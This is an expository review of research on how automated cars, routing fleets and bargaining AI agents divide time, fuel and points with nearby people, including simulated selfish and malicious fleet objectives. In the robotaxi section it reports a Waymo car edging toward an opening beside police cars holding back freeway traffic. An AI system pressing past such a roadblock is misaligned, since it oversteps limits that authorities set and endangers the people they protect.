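Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the 2016 planner treats the driver as a pure follower, who takes the car's future path as fixed and fits her own around it. She could do that only if she knew the path in advance. A real driver sees what the car is doing now and may speed up to close the gap.

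Fisac and colleagues showed what can go wrong in a simulated two-lane highway, with a program playing the human driver. In one test, the automated car started behind the driver in the neighboring lane. When its planner accounted for how changes in the car's path would influence her, the car moved over before it had passed her and they collided. Without that calculation, it passed her first and then merged. In another test, the driver held a steady 24 meters per second. A planner that looked 2 seconds ahead kept predicting that she would accelerate out of the way, and the car had to brake abruptly when she didn't.

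Their own planner works on two time scales. One part plans the car's exact movements for the next half second. The other looks 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps and assumes a human driver who responds to each move as it happens, sometimes imperfectly. This planner completed merges and overtaking maneuvers that a short-range planner did not.

The car also put pressure on the driver. In one version of the overtaking test, it first closed in on her from behind, because the model predicted that this would give her a reason to change lanes and let it pass. If she stayed in her lane, the car went around her. Fisac and colleagues had given the car a target speed slightly above hers and a reward for being ahead. They point out that such a car's aggressiveness depends on the objective its designers choose. A better model of the driver can prevent a collision, but it doesn't give her a larger share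 of the gains.

The car was more cautious when it was less sure of its model of the driver. Fisac and colleagues varied a parameter for how closely the planner expected the driver to follow her own interests. At a value of 1 the car overtook her, and below 0.3 it stayed behind, because a less predictable driver made passing riskier. Better predictions could therefore reduce the room that drivers get when a car is unsure about them.

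### A penalty for making someone brake

Designers can also change what the car maximizes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the cost that the planner minimizes:

car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in an alternative).

The alternative is a baseline, the outcome the driver could have had if the car had behaved differently. The weight λ sets how much her loss counts. In the merging example, her baseline is no delay, so the weighted delay is 0 + 3λ if the car cuts in and 4 if it merges behind her. The car merges behind her once λ exceeds 4/3. The total delay then goes back up from 3 seconds to 4, so the courteous car would do worse in an evaluation based on average travel time.

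Because of the "max", the car gets a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but no bonus for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues base this on evidence that people feel losses more strongly than gains. They also wanted to avoid penalizing the car for inconvenience it hadn't caused, which could make it drive too cautiously.

They consider three baselines:

- *Car absent*: what the driver could have done if the car hadn't been there.
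- *Car fully helpful*: what she could have done if the car had done everything possible for her, even blocking other traffic.
- *Car continuing as before*: what she could have done if the car had simply kept up its previous action, such as holding its speed.

In an ordinary lane change, all three give the same answer, because the driver would have carried on undisturbed. They differ when a driver is waiting to turn right and an automated car is approaching from her left. Suppose she loses 3 seconds if the car goes first, and its passenger loses 2 seconds if it slows down for her. With λ = 1, the costs are as follows.

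| Baseline | Driver's delay in the baseline | Cost if car goes first | Cost if car slows down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Car yields |
| Car fully helpful | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Car yields |
| Car continuing as before | 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Car goes first |

The delays are invented, but Sun and colleagues got the same three results in simulation. Under the third baseline, the driver was going to wait anyway, so making her wait adds no penalty. Raising the courtesy weight λ can't change this, because it multiplies a penalty of zero. A designer could therefore advertise a high courtesy weight and still build a car that never lets anyone turn.

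The third baseline has another weakness, which follows from the formula. The planner recalculates every tenth of a second and compares each new plan with what the car was just doing. Once the car starts accelerating toward a gap, accelerating becomes the baseline, so the planner no longer penalizes it.

The second baseline is the most generous to the driver. She can never do better than with a fully helpful car, so the "max" has no effect, and the planner adds her whole cost, minus a constant, to its own. With λ = 1, the planner minimizes the joint cost. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might want a car to be more courteous than human drivers, particularly when it has no passenger. The firm would then bear most of the delay.

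Their other simulations show how the weight λ changes a merge. The simulated world was at one-tenth scale, and both cars started at 0.85 meters per second, equivalent to about 31 kilometers per hour at full scale. With no courtesy term, the automated car merged just in front of the driver and she had to brake. As λ rose, the gap grew until she could keep her speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her.

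Courtesy to one person can burden another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, so it had to use an oncoming driver's lane. When the weight on courtesy, λ, was large, the car waited for her and also backed up to keep the car behind it from getting in her way. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so it did not include the delay to the car behind. Sun and colleagues leave open how to be courteous to many people at once.

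They then tested whether the term helps describe how people drive, using camera recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They used 100 of these to estimate two cost functions, one with speed, comfort, safety and progress toward the new lane, and the other with courtesy added. On the remaining 53, the version with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Because these lane changes weren't used in the estimation, the better fit isn't just overfitting to the first 100. It doesn't prove that the drivers were being considerate, since leaving room also lowers their own risk of being hit from behind. Sun and colleagues add that we may not want cars to imitate even a good model of human drivers.

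Some laboratory evidence suggests that both sides can benefit when an automated car takes a human driver's interests into account. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) reports an experiment in which 21 people and an automated car had to merge into each other's lanes on a simulated highway. The researchers tried six settings for how much weight the car's planner gave the person's reward. Both sides merged faster with a setting that balanced the two rewards.

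### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

People can also predict what a car will do and use that against its passenger. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball compares crossing a street to the game of chicken. Suppose that stepping out now saves a pedestrian *w* seconds if the car stops, and that a collision is as bad for her as losing *K* seconds. If the car fails to stop with probability *p*, stepping out is worthwhile when

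(1 − *p*)*w* > *pK*.

If *w* is 10 seconds and *K* is 10 million seconds (about four months), *p* has to be below one in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much, since some drivers are drunk or looking at a phone. An automated car that reliably stops brings *p* close to zero, so the pedestrian can cross whenever she likes.

Pedestrians gain when self-driving cars yield to them, and passengers lose. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's trip to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children." Pedestrians might not keep their gain for long, though. Millard-Ball notes that cities could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off sidewalks and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. They could instead turn more streets over to pedestrians.

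The argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars will stop, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. While human drivers and automated cars share the streets, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart has to assume that a person might be driving any car.

A car that always yields could get stuck in a crowd. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a proposed solution called Sequential Chicken. The model divides the paths of the car and the pedestrian into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). Working backward from the point where the paths cross, the model calculates the Nash equilibrium for each turn, which gives a probability of slowing down at every distance. That probability rises as the two approach each other,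 but there is always some chance that neither slows down, so the pedestrian can never be certain that the car will yield.

On real streets, a threat to hit people would be indefensible. With the numbers above, a car would have to fail to stop about once in a million encounters to deter a pedestrian. If people stepped out anyway, a fleet with a million such encounters a day would hit someone about once a day. Soni and Fox discuss a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close. This would be far safer, but it would save the passenger time by repeatedly giving pedestrians small frights, which aren't counted in travel times.

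In the experiment, 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle. It carried a safety operator, who could stop it at any time by releasing a handle. For safety, the vehicle went no faster than 0.2 meters per second. The volunteers had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them down by a similar proportion. Every half second, the vehicle's software checked whether the vehicle and the volunteer were about to meet. If so, it chose fast or slow at random, using the model's probabilities.

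The software recorded 572 moments of conflict, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of them. This is weak evidence of who has the natural advantage, because the operator started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each vehicle win. These adjustments were meant to produce close contests, so they pushed the results toward an even split.

Almost none of the volunteers had slowed down when they were 4 meters from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it, and the model fitted this pattern well. The best fit implied that they treated a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox had set the vehicle's figure at 100 seconds and would expect people to put a real collision at something like millions of seconds. But the volunteers knew that the vehicle was slow and that the operator would step in.

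The operator had to make an emergency stop three times. The volunteers involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without someone there to stop the vehicle. Their behavior is a small example of what Millard-Ball predicted, though here a human guaranteed that the vehicle would stop.

### What autosteering does to turn-taking

Two people who meet repeatedly can share the burden of yielding by taking turns. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) studied how cars that can dodge by themselves affect this habit. They paired up 240 people, who steered cars over the internet toward each other on a single-lane road. Half of the pairs drove palm-sized robot cars in a model landscape, and the others drove virtual cars.

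Each pair played ten rounds. A driver's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank with time, and a driver who hadn't arrived after 30 seconds got nothing. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 percent. Let *b* be the value of driving straight through and *c* the cost of swerving. Each driver averages *b* − *c* if both always swerve and *b* − *c*/2 if they take turns, but to take turns, one has to give way first and hope the other returns the favor.

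In half of the pairs, both cars had autosteering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver hadn't. Half of the pairs could send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows how often rounds without autosteering ended in a crash or were part of a turn-taking sequence.

| Cars and messages | Crashes | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
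| Robot, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Virtual, with messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Robot, with messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

With autosteering, crashes fell sharply and turn-taking disappeared, whichever cars people drove and whether or not they could send messages. Drivers also sent fewer messages and waited longer to give way. They swerved before the collision warning 7 percent of the time with autosteering, compared with 38 percent without it. One participant wrote that they let the system dodge and weren't "really concerned about the other driver."

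Autosteering increased people's earnings and their satisfaction with their own performance. Both drivers had the same system, so neither gained at the other's expense. But they lost the chance to halve the cost of swerving by taking turns, and a score based on crashes or total earnings would show only an improvement. An earlier experiment by the same group also found that autosteering suppressed turn-taking. Shirado and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that automation can help people coordinate if it supports their decisions instead of taking over.

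The experiment didn't include pairs in which only one car had autosteering, but the payoffs suggest that this car's owner would do worse than the other driver. A driver who knows that the oncoming car will swerve can go straight every time. The owner of the careful car then bears the loss from yielding, as Millard-Ball's passenger does.

### Robotaxis in traffic

Recordings from real roads suggest that drivers leave automated cars less room. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) analyzed data collected by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. They found 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a nearby human-driven car.

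| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowdown of the car behind over 2 seconds | 2.42 km/h | 1.42 km/h |

The difference in the median gap remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases with similar speeds. The Waymo cars also slowed more after a driver cut in, so their passengers bore a little more of the delay. But the shortest gaps were less common in front of a Waymo car, which doesn't fit the idea that drivers simply bully it. The driver cutting in was also typically going about 7 kilometers per hour faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was usually widening.

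Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit a car they know will yield, or may correctly judge that cutting in front of a car that brakes reliably is less dangerous. The second explanation would mean a gain in efficiency as well as a shift in who gives way. Waymo's cars also leave more space ahead, which could have made these maneuvers possible. The recordings can't show what the drivers were thinking. The data are from 2021, so they probably reflect how people treated Waymo's older, more cautious cars.

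Since then, Waymo has changed how its cars drive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive." A Waymo product director told her that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that overly passive cars get in everyone's way. Passengers and the company gain directly. One rider who had once sat for minutes behind a double-parked car said she now happily takes a Waymo downtown. But a Waymo caught a man off guard in a crosswalk when it began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end. In WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, William Riggs, an engineering professor, describes seeing a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

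These are anecdotes, and none of them measures how much time anyone gained or lost. The safety figures cover far more driving. According to Bindley, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver and, compared with human drivers, had 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* adds that they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Pedestrians share in that gain, so someone who waits a little longer for an assertive robotaxi may still be much better off than with a human driver, though worse off than with the polite robotaxi of a few years ago. Crash totals that combine years of driving can't show whether the more assertive style has changed the risk.

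Other people also do work that crash rates and travel times don't measure. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews video research on robots in public places and describes how people clear space for them and adapt to their movements. When an automated car stops in the road, others may have to work out whether it is yielding or stuck. Human drivers often make this clear by flashing their headlights or honking briefly. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the cars don't use these signals.

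Assertive driving has also brought Waymo into conflict with police and regulators. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo car edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and went back to waiting in line after the officers closed the gap. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month after a series of incidents, including an attempt to pass a police roadblock. The company then suspended interstate driving nationwide, which left its passengers with only local roads and minor state highways.

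## Fleets that choose routes together

Each car that joins a busy road also makes the trips behind it slightly longer. Economists call this kind of effect an *externality*, because one party's choice imposes it on others. Drivers who choose their own routes ignore the delay they cause, but an operator that chooses routes for hundreds of automated cars takes part of it into account, because some of the delayed cars are its own.

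### Two roads into town

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work every morning. They can take road A, which is short but narrow, or road B, which is long but wide. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulate such a choice. (CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles.) If *q* is the number of cars on a road, the travel times in minutes are

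A: 5 × (1 + (*q*/500)²)

B: 15 × (1 + (*q*/800)²).

If all drivers want the quickest trip, they keep moving to A until it is no faster than B. With 755 cars on A and 245 on B, both roads take 16.4 minutes. Traffic researchers call this the *user equilibrium*. No driver can save time by switching roads while the others stay put, so it is the Nash equilibrium of route choice.

The *system optimum* is the division of traffic with the lowest average travel time. Here it puts 597 cars on A and 403 on B. A then takes 12.1 minutes and B takes 18.8, for an average of 14.8, which is 1.6 minutes less than at the user equilibrium. But the drivers on B take 2.4 minutes longer than at the user equilibrium, and each could save almost 7 minutes by switching to A. The system optimum therefore won't last unless someone assigns the roads, charges a toll on A or gets people to take turns.

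The two outcomes differ because of the externality. At the user equilibrium, one more car on A adds about 23 minutes in total to the other drivers' trips, while one more on B adds about 3. A driver who moves from A to B therefore saves the others about 20 minutes in total, but her own trip still takes 16.4 minutes, so she has no reason to move.

### How a fleet gains at other drivers' expense

Real drivers don't reach the user equilibrium exactly, because they have habits and preferences and know more about the road they usually take. Suppose 650 of them take A, which then takes about 13.5 minutes, and 350 take B, which takes 17.9. The average is 15 minutes.

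An operator now replaces the same percentage of drivers on each road with automated cars. The operator knows the travel times on both roads, and the remaining drivers stay on their usual roads. The table gives the average travel times in minutes.

| Fleet | Its cars on A | Its cars on B | Fleet | Other drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 100 cars, shortest time for the fleet | 100 | 0 | 14.38 | 15.41 | 15.31 |
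| 500 cars, shortest time for the fleet | 314 | 186 | 14.98 | 14.88 | 14.93 |
| 100 cars, all on B | 0 | 100 | 19.04 | 14.36 | 14.83 |

The operator of a fleet of 100 cars sends them all down the faster road. Its passengers save 37 seconds compared with before the fleet existed. The other drivers lose 25 seconds on average because the faster road is now more crowded.

With 500 cars, the operator keeps 186 on the slower road, because moving them to A would delay the 314 already there. This also makes A a little less crowded for other drivers. Averaged over both roads, the other drivers save about 7 seconds, while the fleet saves less than one.

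Sharing information wouldn't be enough for this result. If each of the 500 cars knew both travel times and took the faster road, they would fill A until both roads took 16.4 minutes. The average trip would then take longer than before the fleet arrived, both for the fleet's passengers and for the other drivers. The operator of a large fleet avoids this by choosing routes for all its cars together.

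### Five goals for a fleet

Jamróz and colleagues simulate drivers who can change roads. Each driver has a fixed personal preference and an expected travel time for each road. After a trip, the driver updates the expected time for the road taken to 80 percent of the old figure plus 20 percent of the latest travel time. Drivers learn nothing about the road they didn't take, and about one day in ten they choose at random.

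After 200 days, a fleet replaces some of the 1,000 drivers. Each day, its operator knows exactly how many human drivers will take each road, and then divides its own cars between the roads. The system gets 100 days to settle, and the researchers compare travel times over the following 100 days with those from before the fleet.

The operator minimizes

*a* × (fleet's total travel time) + *b* × (other drivers' total travel time).

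The weights *a* and *b* define five goals.

| Goal | *a* | *b* | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, others lose | Both gain, others more |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet loses, others gain | Fleet loses heavily, others gain |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet loses, others gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Fleet gains, others lose | Everyone can lose |
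| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Fleet gains, others lose | Everyone can lose |

A fleet with the selfish goal sends nearly all its cars to A until it has about a quarter of the traffic. As it grows beyond that, it sends a smaller fraction there, down to about 60 percent when it has all the traffic, which is the system optimum. The paper is inconsistent about whether large selfish fleets gain time. According to one passage they lose time, but according to the discussion and the plotted travel times they gain some, though less than the other drivers do.

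The social goal lowers the average travel time, but some people have much longer trips than others. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, measures this inequality by the standard deviation of travel times. In the two-road example, the standard deviation is zero at the user equilibrium and 3.3 minutes at the system optimum.

Large malicious and disruptive fleets make traffic swing back and forth between the roads. A fleet's operator can adjust at once, while people need several days to learn that a road has become slow. An operator might accept delays to its own cars to push other drivers off part of the network and control that part later.

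Another experiment makes this motive more plausible. When people could switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, the malicious and disruptive goals led to the largest fleets. This is probably because people compare the fleet with driving themselves, so an operator can attract customers by making driving worse. The selfish goal led to only slightly larger fleets than the social goal, so an operator wouldn't lose many customers by choosing the social goal, which is best for the city.

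Conditions on the road also affect how much other drivers lose. A selfish fleet gains most when people often choose the slower road, because that leaves the faster one less crowded. When people nearly always choose the faster road, a large selfish fleet helps everyone, and the other drivers gain most. In very heavy traffic, a selfish fleet can't gain much because neither road has spare capacity.

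Two roads are a severe simplification, but automated cars can also gain in simulations of whole towns. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, and replaced a third of them with automated cars that learned which routes to take. The cars' travel times fell by up to 5 percent. Whenever the cars' reward included their own travel time, they had shorter trips than the human drivers. The effect on the human drivers depended on what the cars were rewarded for.

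### Ingolstadt and Provins

Psarou and colleagues used a simulation of this kind to find the 0.5 percent improvement in average travel time in Ingolstadt. They simulated traffic on the real street networks of Ingolstadt, in Germany, and Provins, in France. The Ingolstadt simulation has 1,035 vehicles and 306 different combinations of start and destination, while the Provins simulation has 523 vehicles and 517 combinations.

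Each vehicle makes the same trip at the same time every day and can choose among four routes. At first, all the vehicles have human drivers, who learn from experience for 300 days. Some of the drivers then switch to automated cars, which keep the same trips and routes. Before it leaves, each automated car gets an estimate of the travel time on each route, based on vehicles that made the same trip earlier that day.

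The cars train by reinforcement learning for 10,000 simulated days, and the researchers then measure travel times over 100 more. Each car has its own policy, and no central operator directs them. In the selfish version, a car earns more reward the sooner it arrives, so the gain goes to whoever is riding in it, or to its operator if it is a taxi.

In Ingolstadt, with automated cars making up 40 percent of the traffic, they got 3.74 percent faster than the drivers they had replaced. The remaining human drivers got 1.66 percent slower. Writing an improvement as a positive number, the average over all vehicles is

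0.6 × (−1.66) + 0.4 × 3.74 = −1.00 + 1.50 = +0.50 percent.

On a trip that used to take 20 minutes, a person in an automated car saves 45 seconds and a human driver loses 20 seconds, for an average saving of 6 seconds. Human drivers also lost time in Provins, and in both cities they lost time at every share of automated cars that Psarou and colleagues tried.

### Charging a car for the delay it causes

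Psarou and colleagues then changed what the cars learn to maximize. The new reward is

−(own travel time) − β × (delay to everyone else),

where β sets how much other people's delay counts. To measure the delay, they run the same day again without the car, while every other vehicle keeps its route and departure time. The *marginal cost* is the total difference in the other vehicles' travel times. The courtesy term for merging cars can use the same baseline, in which the car is absent, but it covers one driver and this covers the whole city.

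The idea of a marginal-cost reward comes from road pricing, in which drivers pay a toll equal to the cost of the delay they cause. A city that charged a real toll could return the money to the people who lose time. An automated car with a marginal-cost reward behaves as if it were paying the toll, but the city collects no money to return.

The two-road example shows how the weight should work. If all 1,000 cars use β = 0, they end up at the user equilibrium. With β = 1, each car counts its whole effect on total travel time, so together they reach the system optimum. With β = 0.1, 715 cars settle on A and trips average 15.7 minutes, so even this small weight achieves nearly half of the possible saving.

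A small weight also helped in Ingolstadt. The next table shows the changes in travel time when 40 percent of cars are automated, with improvements again as positive numbers. The figures for β = 0.2 are calculated from rounded differences that Psarou and colleagues report.

| Reward for automated cars | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
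| β = 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| β = 0.2 | about −1.0% | about +2.5% | about +0.4% |

At β = 0.1, human drivers recover more than a third of what they lost, but they are still slower than before the automated cars came.

Psarou and colleagues conclude that automated cars are better off when they act socially. But the gain is only 0.05 percentage points, while the results for automated cars varied by about 0.7 points between repetitions. They report a gain in both cities, so it may be real. The safer conclusion is that a small weight does not noticeably harm the automated cars.

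When the weight doubles to β = 0.2, human drivers gain another 0.1 points and the automated cars lose 1.3 points. Average travel time is slightly longer than with selfish cars. At β = 0.5, the automated cars do even worse and average travel time rises further. In Provins, human drivers also gained as the weight increased. At β = 1, the two groups' travel times were close, but automated cars and traffic as a whole were slower.

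This is puzzling, since in theory β = 1 should produce the lowest average. The learning method is a likely cause. A car has to judge its four routes from a sum of small changes in a thousand other trips, while hundreds of other cars are changing their own routes. A larger weight makes this noisy sum count for more. If that's the reason, a better learning method could let cars consider others more while delaying their own passengers less.

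### When only some cars are considerate

Measuring every car's marginal cost is slow, taking 4.14 million extra simulations for 414 automated cars over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the considerate reward only to the cars whose routes matter most to everyone else. To find them, they simulated 800,000 combinations of route choices and checked how much the average total travel time differed depending on which of its four routes each car took.

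All of the considerate cars in this table used β = 0.1, and the rest of the automated cars were selfish.

| Considerate cars | Human drivers | Considerate cars' change | Selfish cars' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with most impact | −1.17% | +3.51% | +4.05% |
| 40% with most impact | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% |
| 10% with most impact | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% |
| 10% at random | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% |

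Making the top 40 percent considerate kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required about 40 percent fewer extra simulations, including those used to choose the cars. But the considerate cars gained less than the selfish ones. In the most extreme case, about 41 considerate cars became slightly slower than the drivers they had replaced, while the other automated cars became 4.21 percent faster. Automated cars as a group still gained 3.78 percent, so an operator with all 414 cars would hardly notice the slowdown, though it would be noticeable to anyone who owned one of the 41 slower cars.

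Being considerate may not explain the whole gap. The 41 cars aren't typical, since Psarou and colleagues picked them for the effect of their routes. The paper also doesn't report how the same cars did when selfish. When the researchers picked 10 percent at random, the considerate cars gained only 0.33 points less than the selfish ones. In either case, an owner who could choose the setting would have a reason to choose selfish, so owners may not keep their cars considerate voluntarily.

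### Drivers who stop learning

In the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations, human drivers stop learning on the day the automated cars arrive. They then choose routes with the same probabilities every day, however crowded a route becomes, which probably affects how the gains are split. If people in the two-road example always moved to the faster road, a fleet of 100 cars filling A would cause enough people to move to B to bring both roads back to 16.4 minutes, and nobody would gain or lose. Human drivers in the two-road simulation did keep learning, but their fixed preferences stopped them from adjusting completely, and a small selfish fleet still gained at their expense.

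The number of trips is also fixed. If automated cars made some roads faster, people might make more trips, which could use up part of the gain. The effects are small, and a change of 1.66 percent would be hard to detect on real streets, where weather and roadworks can matter far more.

Repeating the experiment on real streets with the same method would be impractical, because it would take 10,000 days of commuting, or 27 years. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that simulators aren't ready to replace such training, since they only roughly reproduce how people choose routes. The researchers tested the learning with 22 vehicles and two routes, one of which was best for everyone. A single automated car quickly found the better route, but when ten learned at the same time, several standard methods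 still hadn't found it after 8,000 simulated days. Human drivers would bear part of the delay caused by such cars experimenting.

### When the automated cars pay

Automated cars can also accept longer trips so that other drivers save time. In the last row of the two-road table, the operator sends all of its 100 cars down the slow road. Each passenger loses 4 minutes, and the other 900 drivers save 38 seconds each. In total, the fleet loses about 404 minutes and the other drivers save about 572, which brings the average travel time very close to the system optimum. In the simulation by Jamróz and colleagues, small fleets with the social goal also accept longer trips to save other drivers time.

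A fleet with the altruistic goal counts only other drivers' time. It sends nearly all its cars down whichever road is slower, and its losses rise steeply as it grows. Once most cars belong to the fleet, it is delaying many people to help a few, so travel times become longer on average and very unequal. The goal makes more sense for a small fleet with no one on board. Jamróz and colleagues suggest vehicles carrying goods that don't spoil, whose owner would lose little from a longer trip.

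Smoothing stop-and-go traffic is a way to help that takes less sacrifice. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and a wave of braking travels backward along the road. A car that leaves a gap and holds a steady speed can absorb the wave, so the drivers behind it don't have to brake. Researchers first tried this on a circular track with 22 cars, one of them automated. *Control of multi-agent systems*, a 2023 review, reports that fuel use fell by 43 percent and heavy braking by 98 percent. The benefit varied between runs, and *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) also reports reductions of 27.9 percent in fuel use and 74.4 percent in excessive braking.

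In November 2022, a group of universities tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days with 100 specially equipped cars, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The clearest published measurement covers only one of those cars. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) follows it through a single traffic wave during the morning rush, using roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among the vehicles ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 meters behind it, which is 52 percent lower. The wave continued in a lane without an automated car.

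The benefit faded about 600 meters behind the car, where speeds began to swing again. Over the full 1,400 meters behind it, speeds varied slightly more than over the same distance ahead. One wave is also too few to judge how reliably the method works, and steadier speeds don't necessarily mean shorter trips.

Evidence on the energy saved by all 100 cars is less direct. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) repeats the researchers' report that energy use fell for all drivers but gives no figure. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) puts the saving at 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars, but this figure needs some caution because it comes second-hand, from a summary of a Berkeley blog post. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) also explains that the project's estimates of energy savings rely heavily on models of how much energy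 vehicles use.

The designers' simulations give a better idea of how the gains might be split. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, first rewarded the automated car for saving its own fuel. Most of the resulting policies made fuel economy worse, and those that saved the car fuel didn't help traffic as a whole. The next reward also counted the fuel used by the 24 human drivers behind the car. Fuel economy then improved by 20 percent overall and by 27 percent for the automated car. The researchers had also given the car more information and a longer planning horizon, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

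If those figures hold on real roads, the owner of a smoothing car also saves fuel, unlike the passengers sent down the slow road. The owner may lose some time, though. In simulated traffic waves, the low-speed version of the final controller improved fuel economy by up to 23 percent but lowered average speed by about 2 percent. At a simulated bottleneck, speed and fuel economy both improved. In free-flowing traffic, the same version slowed cars by 28 percent, so Jang and colleagues used another version above 60 miles per hour.

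The driver also had some extra work. Hayat and colleagues report that the system could switch itself off when another vehicle cut in closely, and the driver then had to open a new gap manually before switching it back on.

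## AI agents that bargain with people and for them

A person who dislikes the terms an AI agent offers in a bargain can turn them down and leave the agent's principal with nothing, whereas drivers can't refuse the longer trip that a fleet's choice of roads imposes on them. Firms already use AI agents to bargain. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart, whose chatbots negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS, which has used a bot to haggle with customers.

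### People against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues had 78 students in Osaka play ten rounds of a bargaining game. In each round, two players divide 100 points. Player 1 makes an offer. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a final offer. If player 2 refuses again, both get nothing. With each new stage, player 1's points lose 40 percent of their value and player 2's lose 60 percent.

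Players who cared only about points would reason backward, as in Rubinstein's model. In the last stage, player 1 could keep nearly all 100 points, but by then they would be worth only 36 to player 1. Player 2 can match this in the second stage by offering 60 points, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves player 2 with 40 points, which are worth 16 to player 2 (40 × 0.4). Player 1 can therefore offer 16 points in the first stage and keep 84.

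The students played under one of three arrangements, with 26 in each. Some played against each other. Others played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not go to anyone. The rest also played against GPT-5.4, but each had a 50 percent chance of being paid based on what an AI agent had earned from someone else, instead of their own result. To avoid hinting at how people should behave, the instructions didn't point out that points given to the AI could end up with another student, but most participants understood the rule.

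| | Against a person | Against AI, no one gets its points | Against AI, a student may get its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Person's average points as player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's average points as player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

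People offered the AI less than they offered each other, and earned more from it when they moved first. Averaged over both roles, people in this game earned no less against an AI than against each other: about 44.7 points a round against another person, 46.5 against the AI whose points went to no one, and 47.9 against the AI whose points could go to a student.

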